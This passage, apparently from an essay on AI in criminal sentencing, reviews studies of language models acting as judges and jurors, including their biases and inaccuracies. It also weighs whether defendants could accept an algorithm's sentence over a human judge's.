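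Chiao argues that we should compare software with existing courts rather than with an ideal that no court has reached. In *Artificial Intelligence and Sentencing* (2022), Sigrid van Wingerden and Mojca Plesničar reply that even a small improvement has to be an improvement toward something. They are right, but we don't always need a complete theory to recognize an improvement. If the judge in the example had given 300 days, the algorithm would have been closer to the right sentence under all three theories. Hardly any theory would allow a defendant's wealth alone to change his prison sentence, so researchers can test whether it does without knowing what the sentence should be.

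### Language models as judges

In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2025) gave OpenAI's GPT-4o a simulated appeal in a war crimes case that Holger Spamann and Lars Klöhn had earlier given to 31 American federal judges. The four versions of the case varied whether the defendant was sympathetic and whether the lower court's decision followed precedent. Sympathy influenced the judges but precedent didn't, and the reverse was true of GPT-4o. Prompts that encouraged it to behave more like a human judge didn't work. Law students had also followed precedent. Tech.co's *Study* reports that they did so 85% of the time and GPT-4o more than 90%.

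The result could support either side. Someone who wants courts to apply the law will prefer GPT-4o, and someone who values mercy may prefer the judges, although a defendant's appeal to sympathy isn't always a good reason for mercy. Posner leans toward the judges. University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones* reports an April 2026 lecture in which he asked whether anyone would want law students to be judges. He also described an experiment in which AI models made no mistakes in deciding which jurisdiction's law applied to a dispute, while human judges were inconsistent and occasionally got the facts or the law wrong.

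Posner himself objects that the reasons a model gives may not be what produced its decision. He admits that judges' published reasons also differ from their real ones. For a case that could go either way, he said, "I want a human to flip the coin so we can argue about it." This is an argument about accountability, since a human's coin flip would be no fairer than a machine's.

A model that ignores sympathy in one appeal can still be influenced by other legally irrelevant details. In *LLMs on Trial*, Hu, Xue and colleagues (2025) started from 1,100 Chinese judgments and changed one detail at a time, such as the defendant's sex, the judge's age or whether the court broadcast the trial online. This produced 177,100 versions. For each detail, they left out crimes where it could matter legally, such as bribery when the detail was the defendant's occupation. With 15 models on their least random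 setting, the changes altered the outcome in more than 15% of cases on average.

With 96 comparisons per model, chance alone should produce about five apparent biases at the usual 5% threshold. Fourteen of the 15 models had significantly more than that. Where a defendant's sex made a difference, women generally received shorter sentences, and people with a rural household registration tended to receive longer ones. Earlier researchers had found both patterns in human courts.

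The models' sentences differed from the real ones by an average of 65 months, too much for practical use. Hu and colleagues also found that the more accurate models were more biased. A model that copies judges more closely seems to copy their prejudices too. Newer and larger models were no fairer, but most of those tested were small or medium-sized and didn't reason step by step before answering.

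Liu (2026), in *Assessing Cognitive Biases in LLMs for Judicial Decision Support*, ran a much smaller test, with ten answers per prompt from five models. In one scenario, the defendant had stolen from patients and was either a doctor or a receptionist. Earlier research had found that people sentenced the higher-status defendant to about eight months more. DeepSeek V3.1 gave the doctor about a year more, while ChatGPT 5 Instant, ChatGPT 5 Thinking and Gemini 2.5 Flash gave the two defendants sentences within about three months of each other. Claude Sonnet 4 gave no usable answer. In another scenario, an expert witness's university influenced the models less than it had influenced people. But when the models rated the likelihood of a death sentence out of ten, their answers ranged from 3 to 9, so the outcome for a defendant could have depended on which answer the court received.

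The language models in *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad* (2025) took the qualifying exam for Poland's National Appeal Chamber, which hears disputes over public contracts. They averaged 72% for factual correctness and less than 40% for legal reasoning. The human examiners warned that one answer "looks legitimate until you read it carefully". When another language model graded the answers, its marks differed substantially from the examiners' marks. Volokh's competition would therefore need human experts with enough time to read carefully.

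Simulated juries have human weaknesses as well. *When Does Defendant Statement Matter* (September 2026) reports that language models playing jurors stuck to their first impressions and favoured defendants whose outlook they shared. A statement from the defendant could help or harm him. The simulation used only text, so the models had no information about whether he looked sorry.

### What better software would fix

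Companies have already replaced many of the models in these tests, and future ones may do much better. The table shows which objections better performance would resolve and which would remain.

| Objection | Would better software answer it? | What else could help |
|---|---|---|
| Irrelevant details change the sentence | Yes, if tests confirm it | Repeating the tests for every new version |
| The program overlooks an unusual fact | Largely | A person who can reopen the case |
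| The stated reasons aren't the real ones | Perhaps | An appeal court that checks the reasons |
| Nobody agrees on what the offender deserves | No | A decision by the legislature |
| Nobody can answer for the sentence | No | A named official who has to explain it |
| Nobody in the community has blamed him | No | A magistrate who reads the file and adopts the sentence |
| No judge could have been in his place | No | A human judge or jury |

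Only the last objection clearly requires a human to make the decision. The two before it require a person to understand the decision and take responsibility for it, which would take less time than sentencing from scratch but much more than signing it.

### What the public accepts

A criminal sentence may fail to convey blame if the public considers it illegitimate, even if it is fair. In 2022 Benjamin Chen, Alexander Stremitzer and Kevin Tobia published experiments with about 6,000 Americans, who rated proceedings before a human judge as fairer than similar proceedings before an AI. The gap narrowed if the AI gave the person a hearing and made its decision easier to understand. Gizem Yalcin and colleagues (2023) found that people trusted human judges more than algorithms, and trusted algorithms less in emotionally complex cases.

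Both teams used invented cases and collected their data before ChatGPT came out, so attitudes may have changed since. Judges at least seem comfortable with AI as a tool. For Northwestern University's *Federal Judges Report Broad Adoption of AI Tools* (2026), researchers approached 502 American federal judges in December 2025 and received 112 responses. But using ChatGPT for research doesn't mean a judge would let it sentence anyone, and a survey of judges doesn't measure what defendants think.

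### A fairer machine that the defendant may refuse

Suppose better software has resolved every objection it can. A program treats similar burglars alike, ignores their wealth and ethnicity, and beats human judges on every other measure of fairness that people agree on. It would give a convicted burglar 18 months. He can accept that sentence or go before one of five judges, without knowing which one. Depending on the judge, he would get 12, 18, 24, 30 or 36 months.

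If he refuses, he faces 24 months on average and has only a one in five chance of a sentence shorter than the program's. Most people would probably accept. A law against the program would then keep burglars like him in prison six months longer on average so that a human could sentence them. Anyone who supports such a law because of Duff's theory or role reversal has to explain why a human decision justifies six more months in prison for someone who would prefer the program's sentence.

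The critic can answer that the choice isn't only the burglar's, because a trial also belongs to the victim and the public, who may want one of their own to say that burglary is wrong. But courts already let a defendant give up a great deal, including the whole trial if he pleads guilty. A magistrate could also read the file, hear the victim and tell the burglar in person why he is going to prison for 18 months. This would satisfy much of Duff's theory without him losing six months.

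Suppose the burglar refuses automated sentencing because he would rather risk 36 months than have nobody listen to him. If only the sentence matters, he is making a mistake, and the state could save money by removing the choice. Most people would think that removing it wronged him, which suggests that a human judge has some value apart from the sentence she gives. It doesn't follow that the state should force a human judge on burglars who don't want one.

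A burglar's choice is real only if a human judge remains available on reasonable terms. If 95% of burglars accepted the program, courts might cut the number of judges until anyone who refused had to wait months in jail for a hearing. A burglar would still have a choice under the law, but he would be in much the same position as the innocent passenger who pleads guilty because contesting the charge costs too much.

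The example also assumes the burglar is guilty. It would be harder to offer the man with the bicycle a program that judged his honesty better than people could, because the test is what ordinary decent people would think of him. A program might predict their judgment very accurately, but if they disagreed with it after hearing his story, the prediction would be wrong.
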